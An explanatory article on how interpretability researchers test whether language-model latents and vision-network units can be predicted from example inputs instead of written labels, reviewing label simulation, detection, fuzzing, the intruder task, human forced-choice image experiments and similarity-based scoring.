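# Predicting what activates a network feature from examples instead of a written label

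## What does it mean to predict a feature from examples alone?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of it deals with features, which are numbers the network computes along the way. Each feature is high on some inputs and low or zero on the rest, and researchers want to know which inputs make it high. They usually describe those inputs with a short written label, such as "words for family members". They then test the label by giving it to someone who knows nothing else about the feature, often another language model, and asking which inputs will make the feature high. To predict from examples alone, a person or a model instead sees no label, only some inputs on which the feature is high and some on which it is not, and then predicts whether it will be high on new ones.

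### Features, neurons and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, a feature has a value called its activation. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature broadly, as any function from a network's internal representation to the real numbers. The simplest case is a neuron, one of the network's own units. The paper examines a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that is strongly active on text about reinforcement learning (training a program by reward), such as a request for code in that field, advice on tuning an algorithm, or a sentence about learning to steer a vehicle.

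Many neurons activate on several unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and no short phrase will describe everything that activates it.

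Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to pull these mixtures apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network. Researchers train it to take in the first network's internal state at a token, which is a long list of numbers, and to rebuild that state as a sum of a few components out of a very large stock. If h is the state, the autoencoder approximates it, up to a constant, as

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

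where each d is a fixed direction and nearly every a is zero. Each component is a latent, and a is its activation. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 of them. One autoencoder that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, studied has 131,000, and in their work fewer than 60 latents are active at once. The hope is that a single latent, unlike a single neuron, tracks a single kind of thing.

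Paulo and colleagues put the contexts that activate a latent at less than 0.01 per cent of the relevant text, so someone who read ten thousand random snippets might well not find one. Researchers therefore run a large body of text through the network, sort the snippets by activation and describe the feature from those that activate it most strongly. Choi and colleagues justify this practice by noting that earlier researchers had often learned something useful from the strongest examples, but they also report cases in which the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activity.

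When Paulo and colleagues had a model write labels from the examples that activated a feature most strongly, the labels were concise and specific but did not fit weaker activations. Labels written from examples of every strength fit the full range of activations better, though some were too broad to mean much.

### The usual route, through a label

The standard way to write and test a label comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. As Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues describe it in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, and recorded how active every neuron was at every token. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts with the highest activation on any one token. They then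 gave these excerpts, with the activation printed beside each token, to GPT-4, the "explainer" model, which wrote a short label.

GPT-4, now acting as the observer, then received the label and excerpts that hadn't been used to write it, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. An observer that is a model is also called a simulator. Each prediction is a number from 0 to 10, which Choi and colleagues describe as a probability-weighted average, so a simulator that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 10 predicts 5. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means that the label didn't help.

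The choice of test text also matters. Choi and colleagues, following the OpenAI design, used the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from a fresh part of their data plus 5 picked at random. The random excerpts are meant to penalize vague labels, because a simulator given a vague label will predict activity in ordinary text that doesn't activate the feature.

Most labels scored poorly. In its announcement of the work, under the same title, OpenAI reported labels for all 307,200 neurons in the model, of which a little over 1,000, or about one in three hundred, scored at least 0.8. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) then applied the same scoring method to latents.

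Simulation takes a lot of compute, and it predicts more detail than necessary for a latent, since most of what there is to predict is whether the latent is active at all. In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed treating a label instead as a classifier that sorts text into active and inactive. This leads to two tests that take less compute. In detection, the observer reads the label and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in each snippet. In fuzzing, some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the observer decides whether the marked tokens activate the latent.

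The classifier view also makes it easier to describe how a label is wrong. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An observer who relies on the label "the word *stop*" will get false positives because it is too broad, while one who relies on "*stop* after *don't*" will miss every "won't stop" because it is too narrow.

### Taking the label away

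All of these tests measure a feature through a sentence about it. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object that this assumes an interpretable latent has a meaning that can be stated briefly. They propose instead that a latent is interpretable if a human can tell activating from non-activating examples, whether or not anyone writes an explanation. In their main test, the intruder task, the observer tries to find the one non-activating snippet in a set of five.

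An invented latent will show how the two routes can part. The theme, units of measurement, is one that Paulo and Belrose use as an illustration; the snippets and the latent's behaviour are made up. It is active on the tokens in bold:

- whisk in 250 **ml** of milk
- a rope 12 **m** long
- the parcel weighed 3 **kg**
- a limit of 80 **km** per hour

It is off throughout these two:

- several kilograms of flour
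- she caught the 8 o'clock train

The new snippet to judge is "the wall is six feet high", and the latent is in fact off.

To produce a label, an explainer reads the six snippets and writes "units of measurement", which is reasonable. An observer given only this label sees the word "feet", recognises a unit of measurement and wrongly predicts that the latent is on. An observer given the six snippets instead may notice that every active token is an abbreviation immediately after a numeral, and that the latent was off for the spelled-out word "kilograms", and so correctly predict that it is off for "feet".

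This case was constructed to favor the observer who sees examples. With a more careful label, such as "abbreviated units after a numeral", the label-only observer would also have been right. The case could just as easily have been constructed to favor the label. If all four activating snippets had come from recipes, an observer working from them might have concluded that the feature was about cooking and made the wrong prediction for the rope snippet, while the original label would have led to the right one.

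In symbols, let x be the new snippet and a its true activation. Let E be the set of examples, each with a note of whether the feature is active on it and where. Write f for the observer, g for the explainer and â for the prediction of a. Then the example-only observer computes

â = f(x, E)

and the label-only observer computes

â = f(x, L), where L = g(E).

The second line has an extra step, in which g turns the snippets into one sentence before the label-only observer sees anything. In theory, the label L can't contain any information about the feature that the examples E lack, but an observer may still find the label easier to use.

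An observer can also have both the examples and the label, f(x, E, L), or neither, f(x). Giving the observer both shows whether the label helps someone who already has the examples. In the wall example, the label "units of measurement" might even make the prediction worse, if the observer trusted it over the evidence from the flour.

The condition with neither examples nor a label is the baseline. An observer who knows nothing about the feature can still guess, and the guesses may beat chance if the activating snippets in a test look odd or come from one kind of document. The benefit of examples or a label therefore has to be measured against this baseline. EleutherAI and Paulo et al. tested a similar condition by giving the observer a random label, but a wrong label can mislead an observer who would have done better with none.

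For the comparison to be fair, E has to be the same on both routes, which is easy to miss in practice. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer 40 activating examples for each latent, whereas an observer in the intruder task of Paulo and Belrose sees four at a time. If the label did better under those conditions, the reason could be that the explainer saw 36 more examples.

### Why a low label score is hard to read

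When a label scores badly, the score alone doesn't show why. The feature may have no pattern that anyone could find, the explainer may have missed the pattern or described it poorly, or the label may be good but the observer may have been unable to apply it.

A neuron's score can depend heavily on which label the explainer writes. Choi and colleagues report five candidate labels that a model wrote for a single neuron, with their scores. A label that listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86, while another, about technical information and official documentation, scored 0.01. The neuron and the scoring method were the same, so the difference came from the labels. Someone who had only the second label would have judged the neuron uninterpretable.

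Even the layout of the explainer's prompt can change the score. Lee and colleagues kept the scoring method fixed but replaced the prompt's long column of tokens and activations with plain text and a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, the average score rose from 0.172 to 0.212. With GPT-4, both layouts scored about 0.174, so some of this sensitivity to layout fades as explainers improve. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, but two years later Paulo and colleagues judged labels from Llama 3.1 70b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be about as good as a human's. This is somewhat reassuring about explainers, but it doesn't show that the human's label captured the feature.

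Scores also depend on which model makes the predictions. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, scores were higher on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator than with Llama 70b, and smaller models did worse even at the easier tests of detection and fuzzing. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) raise the same concern, that it is hard to know whether a high score is due to the label or to the simulator's skill at spotting patterns.

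Sometimes the difficulty lies in the feature itself, at least for anyone who looks only at inputs. EleutherAI describes a latent that is active on function words and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common. It makes the model more likely to produce "her" and "she" next. A list of activating snippets would puzzle most observers, and so would any label that an explainer wrote from that list alone. OpenAI also suggested that some neurons may represent concepts that people do not understand or have no words for.

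The example-only condition skips g. If observers predict well from E but badly from L on the same new snippets, then the feature has a pattern they can pick up, and either the explainer lost something in writing the label or the observers lost something in applying it. The example advantage is the example-only observer's accuracy minus the label-only observer's. It can be negative, because observers may do better with a good sentence than with many snippets they have to sort out for themselves.

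The examples-only condition still depends on f. If an observer fails to predict a feature from examples, the feature may have no pattern, or the observer may be bad at finding patterns. The only way to find out is to try a different observer.

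## How well do people predict vision units from example images?

Three years before OpenAI's team published its scores for written labels, vision researchers tested how well people could predict activations from examples alone. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that strongly activate one small part of an image classifier, then asked which of two new photographs would also strongly activate it.

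The classifier was Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A convolutional network passes small filters across an image. Each filter produces a map of numbers, one per region, with high values where the region matches the filter. Borowski and colleagues averaged each map to get one activation for the whole image. Vision researchers call the result a channel, a feature map or a unit. A unit is a feature like those in language models, except that its activation in these experiments can be negative.

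### What happens in a trial

The participant sees 18 reference images for one unit. The nine on one side of the screen activate the unit very strongly, and the nine on the other side activate it as little as possible. Between the two groups are two query photographs, one from the strong end of the unit's activation range and one from the weak end. The participant has to pick the one that activates the unit more strongly.

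Each query image has the numbers 1 ("not confident") to 3 ("very confident") next to it, so one click records both the participant's choice and their confidence. Participants have no time limit. After the click, a frame appears around the correct image, and the next trial begins.

Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice. Someone who guesses will be right half the time. Since one of the two images is always the right answer, a general tendency to say that images activate the unit can't raise a participant's score.

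Borowski and colleagues never described the unit to participants in words. They told the lay participants only that the reference images were the "favorite" and "non-favorite" images of a computer program. Participants could do the task by recognising what the favorites had in common, even if they couldn't put it into words.

### Photographs and synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether feature visualizations help people predict a unit's activations. Feature visualizations are synthetic images that researchers often use to inspect a unit. To make one, a program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the unit's activation. The experiment included ordinary photographs as a simple baseline.

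In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly in 92 per cent of trials with photographs, which were the baseline, and in 82 per cent with synthetic reference images. When they were right, they were also more confident with photographs, and faster by 3.7 seconds on average.

Without reference images, the same people scored close to 50 per cent, so nearly everything above chance came from the examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this kind of gain explanation utility. The gain was about 40 percentage points for the photographs and about 30 for the synthetic images.

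The query images are photographs, which could give the example photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images, and that synthetic images were supposed to capture more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. The synthetic images also activate units about ten times as strongly as any of the photographs. When the team stopped generating them early, at activations that photographs reach, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

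A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, varied which reference images people saw. With only one strongly activating photograph, they were right 73 per cent of the time, against about 65 per cent with one synthetic image. Accuracy rose when they saw nine images instead of one, and when they also saw weakly activating images. With the full set of 18, it reached 91 per cent for photographs. Some participants in the first experiment had said that they worked by exclusion, choosing the other query image when one clearly belonged with the weak group.

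Accuracy with the full set of synthetic images was only 72 per cent this time, ten points lower than in the first experiment, while accuracy with photographs barely changed. The units were different and more than half of the participants were lay people, so the exact figure for synthetic images shouldn't be relied on much.

Thirteen of the 23 participants had no background in the subject, and they did about as well as the ten experts. Participants did slightly better on units the team had picked because they looked easy to interpret than on units drawn at random, but the difference was significant only when the team pooled the results for both kinds of reference image.

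Accuracy varied far more between single units than between groups of units. On the easiest units, which seemed to track clear object parts or shapes, all ten participants in the first experiment were right with both kinds of reference image. On the hardest, only four out of ten were right, because the reference images looked too diverse or what they shared didn't match any familiar concept. Yet in each of the two hardest cases, nine out of ten people succeeded with the other kind of reference image. Failing with one set of examples therefore doesn't show that a unit has no pattern. Participants' correct choices also often surprised Borowski and colleagues, who couldn't tell how participants had made them.

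### Covering part of an image

Someone can know which images activate a unit without knowing what in the images is responsible. If the photographs that activate a unit most all show dogs, the unit might respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. Since the two nearly always appear together, more photographs of dogs won't show which. Advocates of synthetic images argued that such images isolate the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a harder task to test this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

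The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square patch over part of it. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants saw nine strongly activating reference images and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

The team recruited 50 participants online for each kind of reference image. People were right 60 per cent of the time without reference images and 67 per cent of the time with synthetic ones. They did about as well with photographs, or a mixture of the two, as with synthetic images.

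So the examples added only around seven of the 40 points available above the baseline, whereas photographs had added most of the 50 available in the earlier task. If Zimmermann and colleagues had left out the condition without references, 67 per cent would have looked like a modest success at predicting the unit from examples, even though people scored about 60 per cent with no information about the unit.

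They could do this because a patch over a blank sky is unlikely to change much. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how well simple rules of this kind would score without the reference images. Choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible gives 63 per cent, and so does choosing the copy whose patch hides the plainer area.

The two lead authors, who had designed the task, did all the trials themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. In one condition, the team gave participants a fairly direct hint by blurring each reference photograph except for the patch that mattered most to the unit, but accuracy stayed about the same.

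The test itself caused part of the difficulty. The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they couldn't always cover exactly the part of the image that mattered, and for some photographs the two patch positions changed the activation by similar amounts. Accuracy tended to rise as the difference between those amounts grew. Still, the gap between the two tasks is large. People who see examples can learn what sort of image activates a unit while learning little about which part of the image activates it.

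### Larger networks

These results all come from one network from the mid-2010s. Newer networks are larger, and a larger network might give each pattern its own unit instead of packing several into one. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the original task, without the patches, on nine networks.

The smallest network was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images. The set also included vision transformers, which have a different architecture from convolutional networks, and a network trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input. The team drew units at random from each network, 767 in all.

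More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the team's attention checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. They were no more accurate on larger networks or those trained on more data, and they were less accurate on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on GoogLeNet. They did better with photographs than with synthetic images on every network for which the team had both.

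The team decided in advance that only a difference of ten points or more between two networks would matter in practice, and chose enough units to detect one. The study could have missed smaller effects. But the networks differed greatly in size and training data, so if scale alone made units much easier to predict, a study of this size should have shown it.

### A similarity measure in place of the person

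Human responses are expensive to collect. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, a small network, would cost about $25,000. A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel kept the same task but used a formula instead of human participants in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

The formula relies on DreamSim, a program that takes two images and returns a number for how alike they look. DreamSim's developers had tuned it to match human judgements of similarity. Write E⁺ for the strongly activating reference images and E⁻ for the weakly activating ones, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query image q and the images in a set E. For the strong query q⁺ and the weak query q⁻, compute

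Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

Each difference records how much more a query looks like the strong references than like the weak ones. The probability of a correct choice is then

p = σ(α(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α is a constant that sets how confident the choices are. The team fitted α to human results on 5 per cent of the units for which they had them. They call the average of p over 20 trials the Machine Interpretability Score.

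For example, if the strong query has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, Δ⁺ is 0.3. If the weak query has similarities of 0.35 to the strong references and 0.45 to the weak ones, Δ⁻ is −0.1. The gap is then 0.4, and p is above one half. If Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ were equal, the gap would be zero and p would be exactly one half, equivalent to guessing.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared these scores with the human responses from 2023 and found a correlation of 0.98 for the averages of whole networks and 0.80 for single units. The single-unit correlation is close to the limit they calculated. Each unit had only about 30 human responses, and noise in those responses would have kept even an ideal measure to about 0.82.

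They then tested the score on units that no one had yet judged. In GoogLeNet and another network, ResNet-50, they used it to select the 42 units that should be easiest for people and the 42 that should be hardest, and recruited 236 new participants. The participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

Because the scoring needed no paid participants, it could cover more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The average score per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. A 2023 comparison of only nine networks had found no clear sign that better classifiers were harder to interpret from photographs.

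The same pattern appeared within a single network as it learned. The score for a ResNet-50 rose steeply to about 0.93 during the network's first pass through the training images, then declined while its accuracy kept improving. The team suspects that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to understand. In a first exploratory test, they also scored latents from two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic difference from the layer's original units. This is disappointing because sparse autoencoders are meant to produce units that are easier to interpret, but the test was a small part of a study about something else.

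The formula only measures how alike the images look. It has no step for working out what the strong references have in common and checking the query for it. Even so, it predicts quite closely which units people will find easy. This doesn't prove that people solve the task in the same way, but it does mean that a high human score isn't evidence that they do anything more sophisticated.

The ResNet-50 scored above chance even before training. Its units at that stage appeared to depend heavily on colour. If the images that most activate a unit are all blue, an observer can correctly match a blue query to them, even though the network has not learned to use blue for anything.

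Zimmermann and colleagues warn against treating the score as a goal in itself, because networks trained to do well on it could get excellent scores and still be hard for people to understand. The human data behind the score cover only nine networks, so the ranking of the other 800 or so assumes that the score also reflects how well people would do on those.

### More recent tests without labels

Two later studies show people examples without a label, but don't ask them to predict a unit's activation on a new image.

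In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) used an odd-one-out task to check whether a computed measure of similarity between neurons agreed with human perception. They picked two neurons at random and made three sets of ten images. One set came from the first neuron's 20 most strongly activating images. The other two came from the second neuron's top 20, with alternate images going into each set. Participants saw the three sets in shuffled order and chose the one that didn't belong. The task resembles the intruder task that Paulo and Belrose use for text, but with whole sets instead of single items. Participants have to notice that two sets share a theme and the third doesn't. This is easy if the two neurons have little in common, even for participants who couldn't say what either neuron responds to.

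*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested synthetic images for sparse-autoencoder latents. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, looked at sets of four generated images for each of 100 random latents, without seeing labels or knowing which method had made the images. They described what the images in each set had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. The people and both models gave the highest ratings to images from a method called EnergyDPS.

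Better ratings don't necessarily mean better predictions. Borowski and colleagues asked their participants how intuitive they found synthetic images. The answers varied widely and averaged neutral, even though participants had reached 82 per cent accuracy with the same images. An image set can also look clear but suggest the wrong theme. Someone would have to test the new images alongside photographs in the forced-choice task to find out whether they improve predictions.

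### What the extremes leave out

The reported accuracies near 80 and 90 per cent all come from query images at the extremes of a unit's activation range. Borowski and colleagues chose such images to find out how well people could do under the best conditions. Their strong query was always among the 110 most activating of 50,000 photographs. In the 2023 experiment, the strong queries ranked immediately below the top 180 images in a collection of about a million.

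Zimmermann and colleagues repeated part of that experiment with less extreme query images, using ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on the larger image collection. They kept the same reference images but took the strongly activating queries from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating queries from the matching low percentiles.

In a collection of a million images, about 10,000 activate the unit more strongly than an image at the 99th percentile, compared with about 200 in the original version. Accuracy with photographs fell sharply at this first step and kept falling at the later ones. With synthetic images, it dropped almost to chance. Units that people had found easy at the extremes didn't reliably stay easy, so one can't assume that people understand the best-scoring units.

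The harder version would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the top of its range and to another further down, because participants would have studied examples of the wrong thing. The team checked how activations are distributed and found a single hump that tapers off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. They concluded that the queries probably came from the same kind of behaviour as the references. This is only partly reassuring, because a smooth curve shows how many images reach each level of activation but not what is in them, and the content could change gradually from one level to the next. Something similar happens in language models, where Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest examples did not fit weaker activations.

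Whichever explanation is right, people learn much less from nine extreme examples about how a unit responds to ordinary images than a score of 90 per cent suggests.

Borowski and colleagues recorded activations before the network replaces negative values with zero, so their weak images are the ones that push a unit furthest below zero. These images may well have a common theme, which is what allowed participants to work by exclusion. Replacing negative values with zero removes much of the difference between these images and mildly negative ones. By contrast, there is no reason to expect texts that don't activate a language-model latent to have anything in common.

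Queries from opposite ends are also unlikely to look alike. For example, a unit might respond to dogs' faces and very little to cats'. If the weak query is nearly always something like a street or a bowl of fruit, a participant who thinks the unit responds to animals in general will still be right in almost every trial.

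## How well do people and language models recognise a language-model feature from examples?

People could work by exclusion with photographs, but an observer of a language-model latent has to rely on what the activating snippets share. Paulo and Belrose built their intruder task around this, asking the observer to find the one snippet that doesn't belong.

### The intruder task

The idea is older than sparse autoencoders. In 2009, Chang and colleagues tested topic models, which sort words into themes, by asking people to find an out-of-place word hidden among the words of one theme. Paulo and Belrose use snippets instead of single words because many latents are active on several tokens in the same passage.

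In each trial, the observer sees a numbered list of five 32-token snippets, without a label. Four activate the latent being tested. The other, the intruder, activates some other latent but not this one. The latent's activating snippets are sorted by strength into ten equal groups, or deciles, and the four come from one decile chosen at random. The observer answers with the number of the intruder. A random guess is right 20 per cent of the time.

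Double angle brackets mark the tokens on which the latent is active. The intruder has no such tokens, so the researchers mark some of its tokens at random, about as many as the other snippets have on average. Otherwise the observer could identify the intruder by its lack of marks. The random placement of the marks may still be a clue.

With the invented latent for abbreviated units, the four activating snippets might have "ml", "m", "kg" and "km" marked, and the intruder might be "she caught the 8 o'clock train" with "caught" marked. An observer who noticed only that the other four were about measurement would identify the intruder.

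A latent's score is the observer's accuracy averaged over all ten deciles, so a latent gets a middling score if its strongest examples have an obvious theme but its weaker ones look like noise. This test is stricter than the main vision experiments, which used images from the extremes.

The latents came from autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose had trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Each autoencoder has about 32,000 latents. People judged 105 of them, around 26 per layer.

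### How people did

The human participants were the paper's authors. They didn't know which decile a trial came from. They also shuffled the latents so that they would rarely see the same one several times in a row, because a person who has just found the pattern in one trial will remember it in the next, whereas a language model starts each trial afresh.

On average, they found the intruder 64 per cent of the time, rising to 78 per cent in the top decile. A third of the latents scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent, which is close to chance.

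In their July 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose reported an average of 65 per cent on 56 latents, so nearly doubling the number of latents hardly changed the result. The other figures (78 per cent, a third, one in seven) are the same in both versions and may not have been recalculated for the larger set, so I would treat them as approximate.

The score of any single latent is much less certain than the average, because people saw only 10 to 20 trials for each latent. With 15 trials and a true accuracy of 64 per cent, chance alone typically moves the score by about 12 points in either direction. Even so, the scores of two human judges correlated strongly (0.87) on a smaller set of 40 latents with three to five trials each.

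Paulo and Belrose conclude that an observer can decide whether a snippet belongs with the others without a written explanation. Their results support this for most of the latents they tested, at least for judges who know the subject well. Lay participants did about as well as experts on photographs, but they might not on text, where a pattern can depend on grammar or programming syntax. Nobody judged the same trials from a label, so the 64 per cent doesn't show whether examples work better than labels.

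### How models did

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, judged each of the same latents in 50 trials. The rank correlation between its scores and people's was 0.83, so the latents that were easier for people were generally easier for the model too. The order of difficulty matters most if researchers want to use a model to predict which latents people would understand.

People usually scored higher than Claude. Paulo and Belrose welcome this, because a model that outscored people might be using convoluted patterns that no person could see. This reassurance applies only to the models they tested. A newer model might well outscore people, and researchers would then have to check whether it was using such patterns.

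Three other models came fairly close to Claude, with scores that correlated with people's at 0.80 (Gemini Flash 2.0), 0.78 (QwQ 32b) and 0.76 (Llama 3.1 70b). These models' scores mostly correlated more strongly with one another, at around 0.85 to 0.90. Some of that difference is probably due to noise in people's scores, since people judged far fewer trials per latent than the 100 each model judged in this comparison.

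Llama 3.1 8b did much worse. It found the intruder only 27 per cent of the time, and its results had a correlation of 0.52 with people's. A researcher using only this model might have concluded that hardly any of the latents had a recognisable pattern.

### Weaker activations

The intruder was harder to find among weakly activating snippets. Accuracy was up to 20 points higher in the top decile than in the lowest, but it stayed well above chance in every decile. For the latents with the best overall scores, accuracy was above 75 per cent even in the low deciles.

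This looks better than the sharp drop that Zimmermann and colleagues found with less extreme images, but their participants saw only extreme reference images. In the intruder task, all four activating snippets come from the same decile, so observers who have to recognise weak activity also see weak examples. The two results are compatible if a latent's weak examples resemble one another more than they resemble its strong ones.

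In a second version of the task, Paulo and Belrose tested how the pattern changes with activation strength. All five snippets activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile than the other four. They ran this version with Llama 3.1 70b on 3,700 latents.

If a latent is simply on or off and tracks a single thing, its strong and weak examples should look alike, and the observer should do no better than chance, which is 20 per cent. If it tracks something that comes in degrees, such as how cold the weather is, neighbouring deciles should be hard to tell apart and distant ones easier. Which decile supplies the intruder also shouldn't matter. For example, "a cool evening" should be about as easy to spot among four blizzards as a blizzard among four cool evenings.

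Neither prediction held. Llama identified the intruder 51 per cent of the time when it came from the lowest decile and the other four snippets came from the top one. When the intruder was strong and the other four were weak, Llama was right only about 13 per cent of the time, which is below chance. It almost never beat chance when the other four were weak, whichever decile the intruder came from.

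An observer who does worse than chance is systematically drawn to the wrong snippets. This may happen because the strong snippet is the clearest example of the latent's theme, while the weak ones are more varied. The strong snippet then looks as if it belongs, so the observer picks a weak one instead. If so, weak activity often indicates a looser or more mixed set of texts rather than less of the same quality.

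Paulo and Belrose rule out only that most latents are both on-or-off and about one thing. They see no clear evidence of latents that behave like a perfect scale, though they think some probably exist. The percentages are averages over thousands of latents, so a few such latents could easily go unnoticed. People didn't do this version of the task, and they might notice differences in degree that Llama missed.

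### Scoring by similarity

Even without an explainer, the intruder task needs a capable language model for every trial. Paulo and Belrose therefore tried a cheaper method, example embedding scoring, which is close to the formula that Zimmermann and colleagues used for images. An embedding model turns each snippet into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then measures how alike the texts are:

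cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Let E⁺ be a set of snippets that activate the latent and E⁻ a set of the same size that don't. Take one new activating snippet, q⁺, and one new non-activating snippet, q⁻. With "mean" for the average over a set, compute

Δ⁺ = mean cos(q⁺, E⁺) − mean cos(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = mean cos(q⁻, E⁻) − mean cos(q⁻, E⁺)

Each difference is positive when the new snippet is closer to its own group than to the other one.

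Suppose each group contains one vector, (1, 0) for the activating snippet and (0, 1) for the non-activating one, and q⁺ is (4, 3). The length of q⁺ is 5, so its cosine is 4/5, or 0.8, with the activating example and 3/5, or 0.6, with the non-activating one. Δ⁺ is therefore 0.2, and the method places the new snippet in the correct group. If q⁺ were (3, 4), Δ⁺ would be −0.2, and the method would place the snippet in the wrong group.

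The researchers repeat this with many sets and compute an AUROC from the differences. The AUROC is the probability that a random activating snippet ranks above a random non-activating one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Scores computed with an off-the-shelf embedding model correlated at only 0.42 with people's intruder scores. Paulo and Belrose suspected that the embeddings didn't capture the meaning of the marks around the active tokens. Such a model gives two recipes similar embeddings even if the latent is active on "ml" in one and inactive throughout the other.

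They therefore fine-tuned an embedding model with about 400 million parameters on roughly 300 latents from another network, Pythia-160m. For each latent, they made 100 training sets, each with nine activating examples, nine non-activating examples and a new snippet of each kind. Training brought the vectors of snippets that activate the same latent closer together, relative to the other snippets in the batch. The correlation with people's scores rose to 0.78.

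Paulo and Belrose also compared people's intruder scores with fuzzing and detection, in which a model works from a written label:

| Scoring method | What the scorer works from | Correlation with people's intruder scores |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding, fine-tuned | Examples | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Label | 0.77 |
| Intruder task, language model | Examples | 0.75 |
| Detection | Label | 0.48 |
| Example embedding, off the shelf | Examples | 0.42 |

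The methods near the top all use the marked tokens. Detection snippets have no marks, and the off-the-shelf embedding model probably couldn't interpret marks. Agreement with people seems to depend more on whether the scorer can use information about where the latent is active than on whether it has a label. Fine-tuning fits this pattern, since it raised the embedding score's correlation with fuzzing from 0.50 to 0.87 but slightly lowered its correlation with detection.

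Paulo and Belrose used labels to choose the latents for fine-tuning, keeping those that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The embedding model therefore learned from latents that a sentence describes well, and it might do worse on latents that people can recognise but can't easily describe. A label-free score would be most useful for those latents.

### Anthropic's earlier tests

Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024), researchers at Anthropic, described two tests that gave a model examples without labels. They published them in the August *Circuits Updates* and asked readers to treat them as preliminary. The observer was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model of the time.

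The contrastive test grew out of the researchers' frequent difficulty predicting when a latent would be active. For example, a latent that seemed to be about flowers might be active on a description of one flower but not another. Either the latent didn't match the concept, or the researchers had misunderstood it.

To measure how common this was, they started with a list of about a hundred concepts, including photosynthesis, sarcasm and the number 7. For each concept, a model wrote a pair of sentences that were as similar as possible, except that only the first involved the concept. The test used latents that were active on only one sentence of a pair.

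Claude then saw text fragments that activate the latent, with activation values for the most active tokens, and had to say which of the two sentences also activates it. The prompt did not include a label for the latent or the name of the concept. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent, as in the vision experiments, but the two sentences differ much less than photographs of a dog and a street.

Lindsey and colleagues scored the answers by the percentage correct and by a weighted percentage. Each answer's weight is the latent's activation on the active sentence, divided by the latent's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data. If Claude is right about a sentence at 0.9 of the maximum and wrong about one at 0.1, the unweighted score is 50 per cent and the weighted score is 90 per cent. Claude can therefore get a high weighted score even if it predicts weak activity poorly.

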